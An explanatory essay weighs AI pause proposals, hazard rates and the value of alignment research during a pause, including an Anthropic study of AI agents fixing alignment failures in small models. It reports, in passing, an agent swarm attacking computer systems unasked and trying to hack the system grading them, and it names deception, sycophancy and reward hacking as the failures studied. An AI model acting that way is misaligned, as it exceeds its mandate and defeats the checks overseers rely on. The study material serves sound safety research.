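# Temporary and permanent pauses in AI development: what each means for alignment research and for risk

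## What kinds of AI pause are proposed, and what is each meant to lead to?

An AI pause is a deliberate stop to the training of more capable AI systems. In training, a developer uses software to adjust a model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until the model does well on a large body of data or tasks. The developer then deploys the model, which means running it for users. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and frontier development is the work of training their successors, usually with more computing power, better methods or both.

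People call for a pause because developers know how to make AI models more capable but know much less about how to make them pursue the intended goals, or how to check that they do. Alignment research is the work on these two problems. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state the strong form of this worry in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think the field is on course to build superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every strategically relevant activity, with little understanding of how such systems work and no robust way to steer them. By default, they expect humans to lose control of it and probably die out.

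A pause is meant to let alignment research catch up while capabilities stand still, so that the next generation of models is safer than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that frontier development will restart after the pause. Governments might agree on a restart, or one company or country might restart alone, perhaps in secret.

### What would stop and what would go on

Hardly anyone proposes stopping all AI development. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general, and it asked researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. Deployed models and chip factories could have kept running.

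Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a far stricter pause. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction, and its website includes their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before they begin. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission. Further training of a finished model would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. This limit would also apply to models made before the treaty, so companies could do only limited further work on their existing models.

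Deployment would continue but be monitored. Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check that the owner was running models rather than training large ones. Chip factories could keep producing only where the agency can track their output. The agency could also monitor or ban restricted research, which includes designing faster AI chips and improving the methods for training frontier models.

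Alignment research stays legal under the draft, and member states could fund it through voluntary contributions, but it is less clear how freely it could proceed. A technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and the agency would have to decide whether to treat it as alignment or capabilities research. An experiment that exceeded the training thresholds would need an exemption, which requires a two-thirds vote of the agency's executive council.

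### Four ways for a pause to end, or not to

Proposals differ even more over how long the pause should last. Some set a fixed term, some would continue until a condition is met, some give no end date, and some are permanent.

The 2023 letter is the usual example of a pause with a fixed term, though its signatories asked for *at least* six months, and for a government moratorium of no stated length if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and outside experts would audit the protocols. Development would then continue under them. More than 31,000 people signed, but few of them seem to have thought six months was the right length. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a debate among people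 who all considered AI dangerous, reports that the debate's organisers could find nobody to defend the simple six-month version. One common objection was that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would have stopped nothing.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers used the time for alignment. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he would have to carry out such a delay. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers that matter. He changed his mind about speed partly because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and partly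 because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems in the summer of 2026 without being asked to.

Amodei proposed gaining a year or two by slowing development, not by pausing it as the letter proposed to do for six months. Companies would keep training, more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside them to confirm that each model gets the safety work it needs. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A slowdown needs no restart because development never stops, so it is comparable to a fixed-term pause only as an alternative use of about the same amount of time.

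Other proposals replace the date with a condition. The best known is the statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. The one-sentence statement, quoted in full in the institute's announcement *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on building superintelligence that would last until scientists reach a broad consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. By the institute's count, over 134,000 people have signed. The proposed ban seems best described as conditional, since the statement includes the terms on which it would end, although one signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a global ban and not a temporary pause. The proposed ban is also narrower than a pause on frontier development, because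 a company could train a much more capable model and maintain that it falls short of superintelligence.

The weakness of a conditional pause is that someone has to judge whether the condition has been met. The 2025 statement does not specify a test for consensus or a body to apply one. The moratorium that Barnett and Scher favour has the same problem, because it would last until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that this could take decades of dedicated research.

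Some proposals would end a pause when a regulatory or diplomatic condition is met, rather than a scientific one. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, the policy researcher David Manheim wanted a regulator for frontier models, and one version of that idea is to pause only until the regulator exists. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown such as Plan A, a proposal from his group, the AI Futures Project. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Under either condition, development could restart before anyone had solved alignment.

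Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty has unlimited duration under Article XV and lists no conditions for ending it. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that time it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, so that withdrawing does not free it to build what the treaty forbids.

This is still an open-ended pause, meaning it has no end date but can be lifted. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and the agency can change the training thresholds. Treaties of unlimited duration can also end in practice. A note to the article cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles for an unlimited term, and the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has its own proposal with similar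 training limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is explicit that it would postpone superintelligence until people have developed proper safeguards, "potentially decades".

### Who wants a permanent halt?

A permanent halt is a pause that nobody ever lifts and that never breaks down. It may have fewer supporters than talk of a "ban" suggests. Nick Bostrom opens *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by saying that some people have called for a pause or a permanent halt, and names Yudkowsky and Soares as his example. But he adds in a footnote that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. Bostrom thinks long delays are usually a mistake, so he has no motive to soften their view.

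Their own text supports his claim, though they never quite state it outright. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the alignment problem does not look fundamentally unsolvable to them, only far beyond today's researchers. They would like biotechnology to produce people a step or two more able than Einstein or John von Neumann. A large number of such people, given years or decades, might work out how to build superintelligences that are "truly aligned and stable". They consider this the most promising of several routes but are unsure it would work. Presumably they want such a route because they mean it to be used.

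MIRI's staff were blunter in a 2024 document, where they wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile essay in Truthdig, quotes the document and complains that readers of the book would not guess this. Barnett and Scher expect a halt to create the conditions for a more mature field to eventually build the technology carefully.

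A permanent halt has fewer advocates than the word "ban" suggests, though it may well have some. Bostrom mentions people who would support an indefinite moratorium even if the risks were far lower than Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and someone could sign a conditional prohibition while hoping that nobody ever meets the conditions. But a permanent halt may be more likely to come about unintentionally. Bostrom lists a brief moratorium becoming a de facto permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong.

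### Hazard rates

Comparing these proposals requires adding up danger over time, and the usual tool is the hazard rate. This is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or human extinction caused by AI.

Take an invented figure of 0.01 a month. Over a year the cumulative hazard, H, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. This is not quite the probability of catastrophe, because the danger in December matters only if the world has come through the eleven months before it. The formula that allows for this is

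P = 1 − e^(−H)

and 1 − e^(−0.12) is about 0.113, or 11 percent. The correction is small here but grows with H. Ten years at the same rate give a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which could not be a probability at all, and a probability of about 70 percent.

That 0.12 could come from very different sources, and a pause affects each differently. One possible source is models already in use. Bostrom, for instance, worries about a period in which advanced systems spread bioweapons or push states towards conflict while the world waits for something better. This kind of danger is called state hazard, and it builds up the longer models of a given capability are in operation. If all the risk comes from this source, a year's pause that keeps the models running leaves the 11 percent unchanged, unless researchers use the year to make those models safer.

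Now suppose the danger comes from new models. A developer trains three during the year, and each adds 0.04 to the cumulative hazard when it arrives. The total is again 0.12, but this is step hazard, which accrues with each advance to a more capable model, however far apart the advances are. A year's pause removes all of it from that year. If development then resumes and takes the same three steps, the full 0.12 returns, minus the amount by which alignment research has reduced the hazard of each step in the meantime.

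Real systems presumably carry both kinds of hazard, and nobody has measured either. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, similarly separates "state" risk, which builds up while the world waits, from a one-off "transition" risk when superintelligence arrives. However, Binder's state risk is the general background danger rather than the danger of running AI specifically.

Whether step hazard returns depends on the restart probability, which is the chance that development ever resumes, by any route. This probability is close to one for a fixed-term pause that ends on time, and zero by definition for a permanent halt. For a conditional prohibition or an open-ended treaty, it lies somewhere between, and depends on whether anyone ever judges the world ready and whether enforcement holds until then. How do alignment research and the expected outcome change when the restart probability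 falls from one to zero?

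## Is alignment research still worth doing once development has stopped?

Alignment research is usually still worth doing once development has stopped. Its value falls in proportion to the chance that development never resumes, but that chance has to be very high before research during a pause is worth less than research with no pause.

A small calculation shows why. Let q be the restart probability. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if it resumes and nobody has done further alignment research in the meantime. Let f be the share of R that research during the pause removes. The research then lowers the overall risk by

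q × R × f

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the values here are invented. Suppose R is 40 percent and f is 50 percent.

| Restart probability (q) | Risk without research | Risk with research | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 8% | 4% | 4 points |
| 0.05 | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | none |

Now suppose nobody pauses. Development is certain to continue, so q is 1, but researchers have less time before the dangerous models arrive. If they remove only 10 percent of the risk, their work saves 4 points. Research during the pause is worth more than this when q × 0.5 is greater than 0.1, or q is above 0.2. If a pause has an even chance of lasting forever, the research still saves an expected 10 points, two and a half times as many as without a pause.

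R cancels out of that comparison only if a restart is exactly as dangerous as uninterrupted development would have been. If the restart were more dangerous, with R at 50 percent, the break-even point would fall to 0.16, because research is worth more when the danger is greater. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to whether the pause itself is a good idea. At q = 0.2, research lowers the risk by 4 percentage points with or without a pause, but the remaining risk is 4 percent with the pause and 36 percent without it.

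The result depends mostly on the assumption that a pause raises f from 10 to 50 percent, and length alone doesn't do that. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a LessWrong post on the proposal, argues that ten years of delay are not clearly better than five, because the risk depends so heavily on how people use the time. If funding disappeared when the pause began and f stayed at 10 percent, the break-even point would be q = 1, and no pause could make the research more valuable. It also matters whether researchers can make progress without new models to study.

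The value of f may also depend on how development restarts. Governments that agree to resume would presumably use whatever safety methods researchers had produced, while a secret project in a hurry might skip many of them. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, reports a conversation with antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs. Antra thought that politics would make an agreed restart "virtually impossible", but also doubted that any regime could regulate training for more than three or four years before somebody defected. The post describes the conversation as casual and not especially rigorous, so these are one person's guesses. Still, it is plausible that both are right, in which case q would be high and almost all of it would come from the kind of restart that research helps least.

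Suppose an agreed restart has a 5 percent chance and a secret or unilateral one has a 50 percent chance. If research removes half the risk of an agreed restart but only a fifth of the risk otherwise, it lowers the risk by 40 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 5 points. The simple formula, with q at 0.55 and f at 50 percent, gives 11. This seems to be a reason to prefer safety methods that are public and easy to apply, since a hurried project might still use them.

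### The first year and the tenth

The 20 points in the top row of the table are the value of a whole research program, so they aren't enough to decide whether another year of it is worth funding. Suppose each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk, so that f grows as the pause goes on. Starting from 40 percent, the first year saves 10 points, the second saves 7.5 and the tenth saves 0.75. By then the program has saved nearly 38 points and brought R down to about 2.3 percent, and an eleventh year would save just over half a point. Each saving has to be multiplied by q, so at q = 0.5 the tenth year is worth less than 0.4 points.

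The total value of alignment research matters to a government deciding whether to continue it after signing a treaty. A foundation choosing nine years later between another alignment grant and better treaty monitoring needs to consider the marginal value of more research. The program can be valuable overall even if its tenth year adds too little to justify the money.

A constant proportional decline is a common modelling choice. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses one in an economic model of a frontier laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies each later hazard by e^(−S). With the usual share of computing power going to safety, a month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. This is about 64 percent a year, much faster than a quarter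 a year. But Gan chose this rate to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

Progress might also be much less even than this. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the possibility that an AI system is either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between. If the problem is also hard, early research achieves almost nothing because the field is still far from a solution, and extra research achieves little once the field has done enough. The large gains come in the middle. The marginal value of research would then rise before it declines, so the tenth year could easily be worth more than the first, and a one-year pause might not improve safety at all.

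### Research can change the chance of a restart

So far q, the probability that development restarts, has been fixed, but people will decide whether to restart partly based on what researchers have achieved. Suppose that without research, R, the risk of catastrophe if development restarts, is 40 percent and q is 0.2, for a total risk of 8 percent. Research cuts R to 20 percent, but this success makes governments much more willing to resume, so q rises to 0.6. Total risk is then 0.6 × 20 = 12 percent, higher than before even though a restart is half as dangerous.

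In general, research that reduces R by a share f lowers the total risk only if it multiplies q by less than 1/(1 − f). If it halves R but doubles q, from 0.2 to 0.4 in this example, the total risk is unchanged.

The chance of catastrophe rises from 8 to 12 percent, but the chance of a restart that goes well rises from 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent. These are increases of 4 and 36 percentage points. If both outcomes are measured against a world that stays paused, the change is worthwhile if the gain from a safe restart is more than one ninth of the loss from a catastrophe. People disagree enormously about that ratio because it depends on how good they think a world without advanced AI would be.

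If the people deciding on a restart estimated the risk correctly and cared about everyone it affects, a higher q would not be a concern, because they would restart only when it was worth the risk. There is reason to doubt both conditions. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that people who deploy a powerful AI may consider the danger to themselves but largely ignore the loss to everyone else, including people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. They would therefore accept more risk than is good for society, up to some limit. Safety research might bring the risk just below that limit, leading them to deploy a system whose expected value for society was still very negative.

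The same argument applies to a restart. Suppose governments will resume development once they think the risk is below 25 percent, while a decision that gave everyone's interests full weight would require it to be below 5 percent. If R is 40 percent, governments keep the pause. If research then lowers R to 20 percent, they restart, and everyone faces a 20 percent risk that they would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while. If governments had waited, more research might have brought R below 5 percent.

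Well-intentioned decision-makers could still restart too early, because some problems are hard for them to see. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, until such a problem appears to be solved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead without a solution. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing extinction risk.

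The earlier numbers would describe this case if legible problems accounted for 20 of the 40 points in R and illegible problems for the other 20. Researchers solve all the legible problems, and a government that can see nothing else wrong restarts development in good faith with a 20 percent risk.

Several people who replied to Dai were unconvinced. One questioned what they called the "halt assumption", the idea that powerful people would stop AI development if they could see unsolved alignment problems. They pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself MechaHitler. If leaders deploy AI despite obvious problems, solving those problems makes the AI safer without accelerating anything. The same person worried that legible problems might be legible because they matter, and that Dai's advice would move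 scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation.

This objection is weaker during a pause than before it. Governments that have stopped frontier development have shown that they will stop for a danger they can see, and they need some reason to start again. The objection still applies in full to a secret restart, since someone willing to break a treaty probably won't wait for alignment researchers to finish.

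Research can also lower q. Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders who understand the problem have a reason to wait. A treaty may also last longer if its members are learning to make their models safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI development that can pause together. In one variant, a 36-month mutual pause with full compliance leaves a 10.3 percent chance of catastrophe, of which 8.9 points come from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If the two match in safety research, the total falls to 1.5 percent, and cooperation remains supportable until month 31.7, the end of the range the model covers. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and don't reliably estimate how long a real treaty would last, but they suggest that sharing safety research with a rival could help keep the rival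 in the agreement.

### What remains if the halt is permanent

The formula includes only the danger of a restart, so it gives research no value at q = 0. But under a permanent halt, people would still be running the models that existed when it began, and those models carry state hazard.

Gan's model includes this danger. Let w be the monthly hazard of the model in use when development stops, and m the monthly rate at which research builds protection against it. Over a halt of δ months, the cumulative hazard is

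w × δ without research, and

w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m with it.

Without research, the danger grows for as long as the halt lasts, but research at a steady rate keeps it from ever exceeding w/m.

In Gan's scenario, w is 0.00235 and m is about 0.086, which corresponds to the 8.3 percent a month given earlier. A year's halt adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard without research and 0.018 with it, a difference of about one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe. The gap is much larger over ten years, when the cumulative hazard is 0.28 without research (a 25 percent chance of catastrophe) and 0.027 with it (just under 3 percent).

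The ten-year figures extend the scenario much further than Gan does, and they probably overstate the value of research. They hold only if researchers keep removing 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard every month for a decade. They also measure the benefit of research against a halt in which nobody learns anything, whereas Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a laboratory learns from studying the models it has deployed. With that half alone, the ten-year risk is about 5 percent, so the dedicated computing power lowers it by between 2 and 3 percentage points. Gan's scenario also starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering, and a halt that began with weaker models would presumably leave less hazard to remove.

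If there is truly no chance that development will resume, the only alignment research that keeps its value is work on existing models. This would include finding out why a deployed model sometimes acts against its instructions, and building better ways to detect and stop this.

In practice, nobody living under a halt could know that it was permanent. Even if they were 95 percent confident, research would still have a value of one percentage point in the table. If the catastrophe were human extinction, one percentage point would be about 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Research could therefore be well worth doing as insurance against an unlikely restart, even if it is never needed.

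Alignment research has to exist before the halt fails, however. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how computing power and banned software techniques could accumulate during a long pause under Plan A. A single secret project could then use AI to improve AI so quickly that it had superintelligence within a week. That is far too little time to start a research program. Even if the breakdown were slower, a society that had closed its alignment laboratories would have to find and train researchers again while the danger was growing.

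*When is AI safety research harmful* makes a similar argument, based on option value, for continuing research when its worth is unclear, because a research program is much easier to stop than to start. A commenter thinks the opposite is often true, since people whose salaries depend on an activity can be very hard to stop, particularly if only they are qualified to judge it. Under a permanent halt both could be right, because an alignment program would be slow to rebuild but might also keep spending money long after another year of research had stopped being worth the cost.

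Research also produces evidence on whether to keep the halt in place. Without research, the field could never reach the confidence that Barnett and Scher require before a restart, or learn that it can't. This evidence can be valuable even if the research doesn't make a restart any safer.

Alignment research during a halt can be valuable even if it only measures the risk of restarting and does nothing to reduce it. Suppose experts think it equally likely that a restart would carry a 5 percent or a 60 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that, compared with staying paused, a safe restart is worth 4 units and a catastrophe is worth −10. Without knowing which risk is the true one, governments would face a 32.5 percent risk and an expected value of 0.675 × 4 − 0.325 × 10 = −0.55 units if they restarted, so they should stay paused. If research could reveal the true risk, they would restart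 only if it was 5 percent, for an expected value of 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3 units. There is a 50 percent chance of that, so the research is worth 1.65 units on average.

This benefit exists only if someone might act on the evidence by lifting the halt. If the halt is permanent by definition, good news about alignment can't change anything. Bad news might still help by dissuading people who were tempted to break the halt.

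### Which work should come first when nobody knows the date?

Researchers in an open-ended pause would not know whether they had two years or forty. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers how the value of such work depends on when people do it. The paper predates the current pause proposals and discusses existential risk in general, but its distinctions apply well to an open-ended pause.

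Ord's main reason for delaying research is "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing a distant threat clearly. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later find that it was the wrong kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

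Other work is better done early. Correcting a field that is moving in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Skills and well-run organisations built early are useful in all the years that follow. Recruiting can compound, because new people recruit others, and Ord thought an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to be finished before the next can begin, so adding more people at the end doesn't help much. He was least certain about serial depth, partly because the examples he knew from business needed only a couple of years of lead time.

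Ord argued in 2014 that nearsightedness is a reason to delay work on a threat, because the threat is easier to see as it gets closer. This reason may be weaker during a pause, when the next generation of models may come no closer and a researcher who waits five years might learn little more about them. Waiting would still help if tools improved or if the likely route to a restart became clearer. But serial depth becomes a stronger reason to start early, because a laboratory racing to its next release has no time for long chains of research in which each step depends on the last.

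Ord returned to the problem of an unknown date in *Broad Timelines* (2026), which gives his own forecast for transformative AI. By this he means roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median year is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that people should plan for the whole range, hedging against an early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, without abandoning projects that need a long time.

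Ord uses writing a book as an example. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have without time constraints. Direct work on AI safety is also worth more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later. Allowing for all this, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, such as being more concrete, and again favoured a balanced portfolio.

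For a pause, the unknown date is when development restarts, and the same reasoning applies with different probabilities. Some researchers would keep tested safeguards ready for existing models and any that a defector could build quickly, in case the pause failed next month. Others could train new people and begin long projects, accepting that a sudden restart might make some of that work useless.

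## Can alignment research advance while frontier models stand still?

Alignment research can probably advance a long way without new frontier models, and further in 2026 than it could have in 2023. It is much harder to say how large f is, the share of the risk from a restart that research during the pause eliminates. If f stays low, a temporary pause does little for safety.

### The case that a pause holds research back

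Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) gives the best-known argument that f would stay low. She reasoned that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so safe AI depends on a feedback loop in which researchers see a model misbehave, try a correction and check the result. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models. She thought developers could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would have had little left to learn from them.

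Users could still trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but Belrose counted this as a lack of robustness rather than of alignment, since a con artist can also manipulate a well-meaning human assistant. She also thought alignment and capabilities research were almost inseparable. One of her examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more useful. If she is right, a ban on one kind of research might stall the other.

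Her historical evidence was the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She said that MIRI, then at the forefront of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She expected a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

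In reply to the essay, David Manheim said several people had already found the supposed need for larger models "suspect". Another commenter, Rafael Harth, accepted that MIRI's approach had failed but denied that this vindicated anyone else's. He argued that if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, MIRI's work was never likely to succeed, and current methods may fail too. He also doubted that making a model behave nicely was real progress, because training might only teach it to play a nicer character. Belrose answered that a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations, so researchers can study this as an ordinary question of how neural networks generalise.

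The commenter RobertM rejected her optimism but made a point that supports her conclusion. He thought GPT-4 lacked the internal structure that would make hidden goals a relevant concern. If so, work on GPT-4 could not have shown researchers how to correct a model that had such goals, and a pause in 2023 would have come too early to help with the problem he cared about most. Another commenter in the thread thought it was still unclear whether GPT-4 represented goals at all.

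Belrose opposed a pause more because of the dangers of tyranny and of fast progress after a pause than because of its effect on alignment research. She allowed that a pause might help the research. But in the same comment she put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 percent, so even research that removed all of it would lower existential risk by at most 2 percentage points.

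### Which of her premises still hold?

A pause today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4. Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, when studying alignment on the available models felt to him like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Those models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

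The attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 supports him on the second point. According to Amodei, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the system grading them. The attack makes it hard to argue that developers can already align existing models so well that researchers have little left to learn from them.

Belrose's historical comparison is also weaker, because theorists before 2020 had no capable models to test their ideas on, while a pause that began now would leave them with many. They could run experiments to test a theory about how models acquire goals, though a false theory might still survive.

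Her point about the feedback loop still holds in one important respect, since nobody can test a method on the next generation of models during a pause. Alignment and capabilities research are also still hard to separate.

Amodei's "gold mine" is a judgment, and people who share his view of current models can still disagree about how long the work would take. He wants laboratories to use the time to work on alignment and interpretability, test models for longer and achieve greater "operational excellence", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in *The Indian Express*. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe the field is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research.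 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work will be enough for later ones.

### What researchers could still learn from existing models

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can continue without new frontier models. Belrose pointed out that researchers can read and change every part of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. She meant this as a reason for optimism about alignment in general, but it also weakens her case against a pause, since researchers would keep full access to the models they already had. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that better interpretability could make people much better at setting bounds on the errors a model might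 make. Ordinary testing can't easily set such bounds because it covers only the situations testers think of.

Researchers could also test models much more thoroughly during a pause than they do now. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, on which developers get feedback more easily. Capabilities would stand still during a pause, so alignment research would no longer fall behind while researchers ran these slow experiments.

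Some of this work needs calendar time more than staff. Suppose a failure appears only after an agent has worked for ten days, and researchers must see whether one correction works before they can design the next. Twenty rounds then take 200 days, no matter how many people work on it. This is an example of what Ord calls serial depth.

Even during a pause, researchers could practise predicting how the next generation of AI will fail. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast a new generation's failures using only what developers knew about the previous one. Researchers could test this on past generations by withholding what they know about a later model, forecasting its failures from an earlier one and checking the result. But a pause would add no new generations to test on, and a forecaster that did well on every past generation might still miss whatever is new about the next.

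Returns to alignment research would presumably decline as researchers exhausted what they could learn from a fixed set of models, and Bostrom expects especially rapid safety progress once the final system exists. How soon returns would decline during a pause is unclear and depends partly on who is doing the research.

### Using AI to do the research

Belrose's essay was about human researchers. Chen and colleagues instead asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to fix ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false; sycophancy, in which it gives in to a user's mistaken belief; and reward hacking, in which it exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

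For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents read each other's findings before they tried again. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on benchmark questions, and another instance of Claude read their code to enforce these rules.

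The score on a benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

For example, if a model scores 40 out of 100 before the training and 85 afterwards, the method has closed 45 points of a 60-point gap, or 75 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

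According to a summary by Anthropic, Claude closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The comparison with humans covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety, who contributed 30 ideas and had up to eight hours to develop each one. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, however, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. On the other four, the average search time was 8.6 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, six researchers' ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while Claude closed an average of 85 percent over several runs.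 The difference between the best results was smaller, with Claude's best method performing only 20 percent better than the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues warn that the two results aren't directly comparable. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's figure is the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI finds promising methods and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

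If existing models can do this kind of work, a pause could produce much more research than human specialists could do alone. The experiments are also small enough to stay legal under strict proposals. An H200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so half an hour of training on one uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The draft treaty's limit for further training of a finished model is 10²³ FLOP, tens of thousands of times higher. Companies might even have more chips for safety work, because they would no longer be training new frontier models.

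AI would also shorten some work that seems to need calendar time. A person might take weeks to propose a method, run the experiment and decide what to try next, but an agent could do all this many times in two days. The agent could not shorten an experiment in which another agent has to work for ten days before anything goes wrong.

The agents still depended on people to define success. When they trained against only one benchmark, their fixes did not generalise, so people have to build several good tests for each failure. The agents would have had no target for a failure too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

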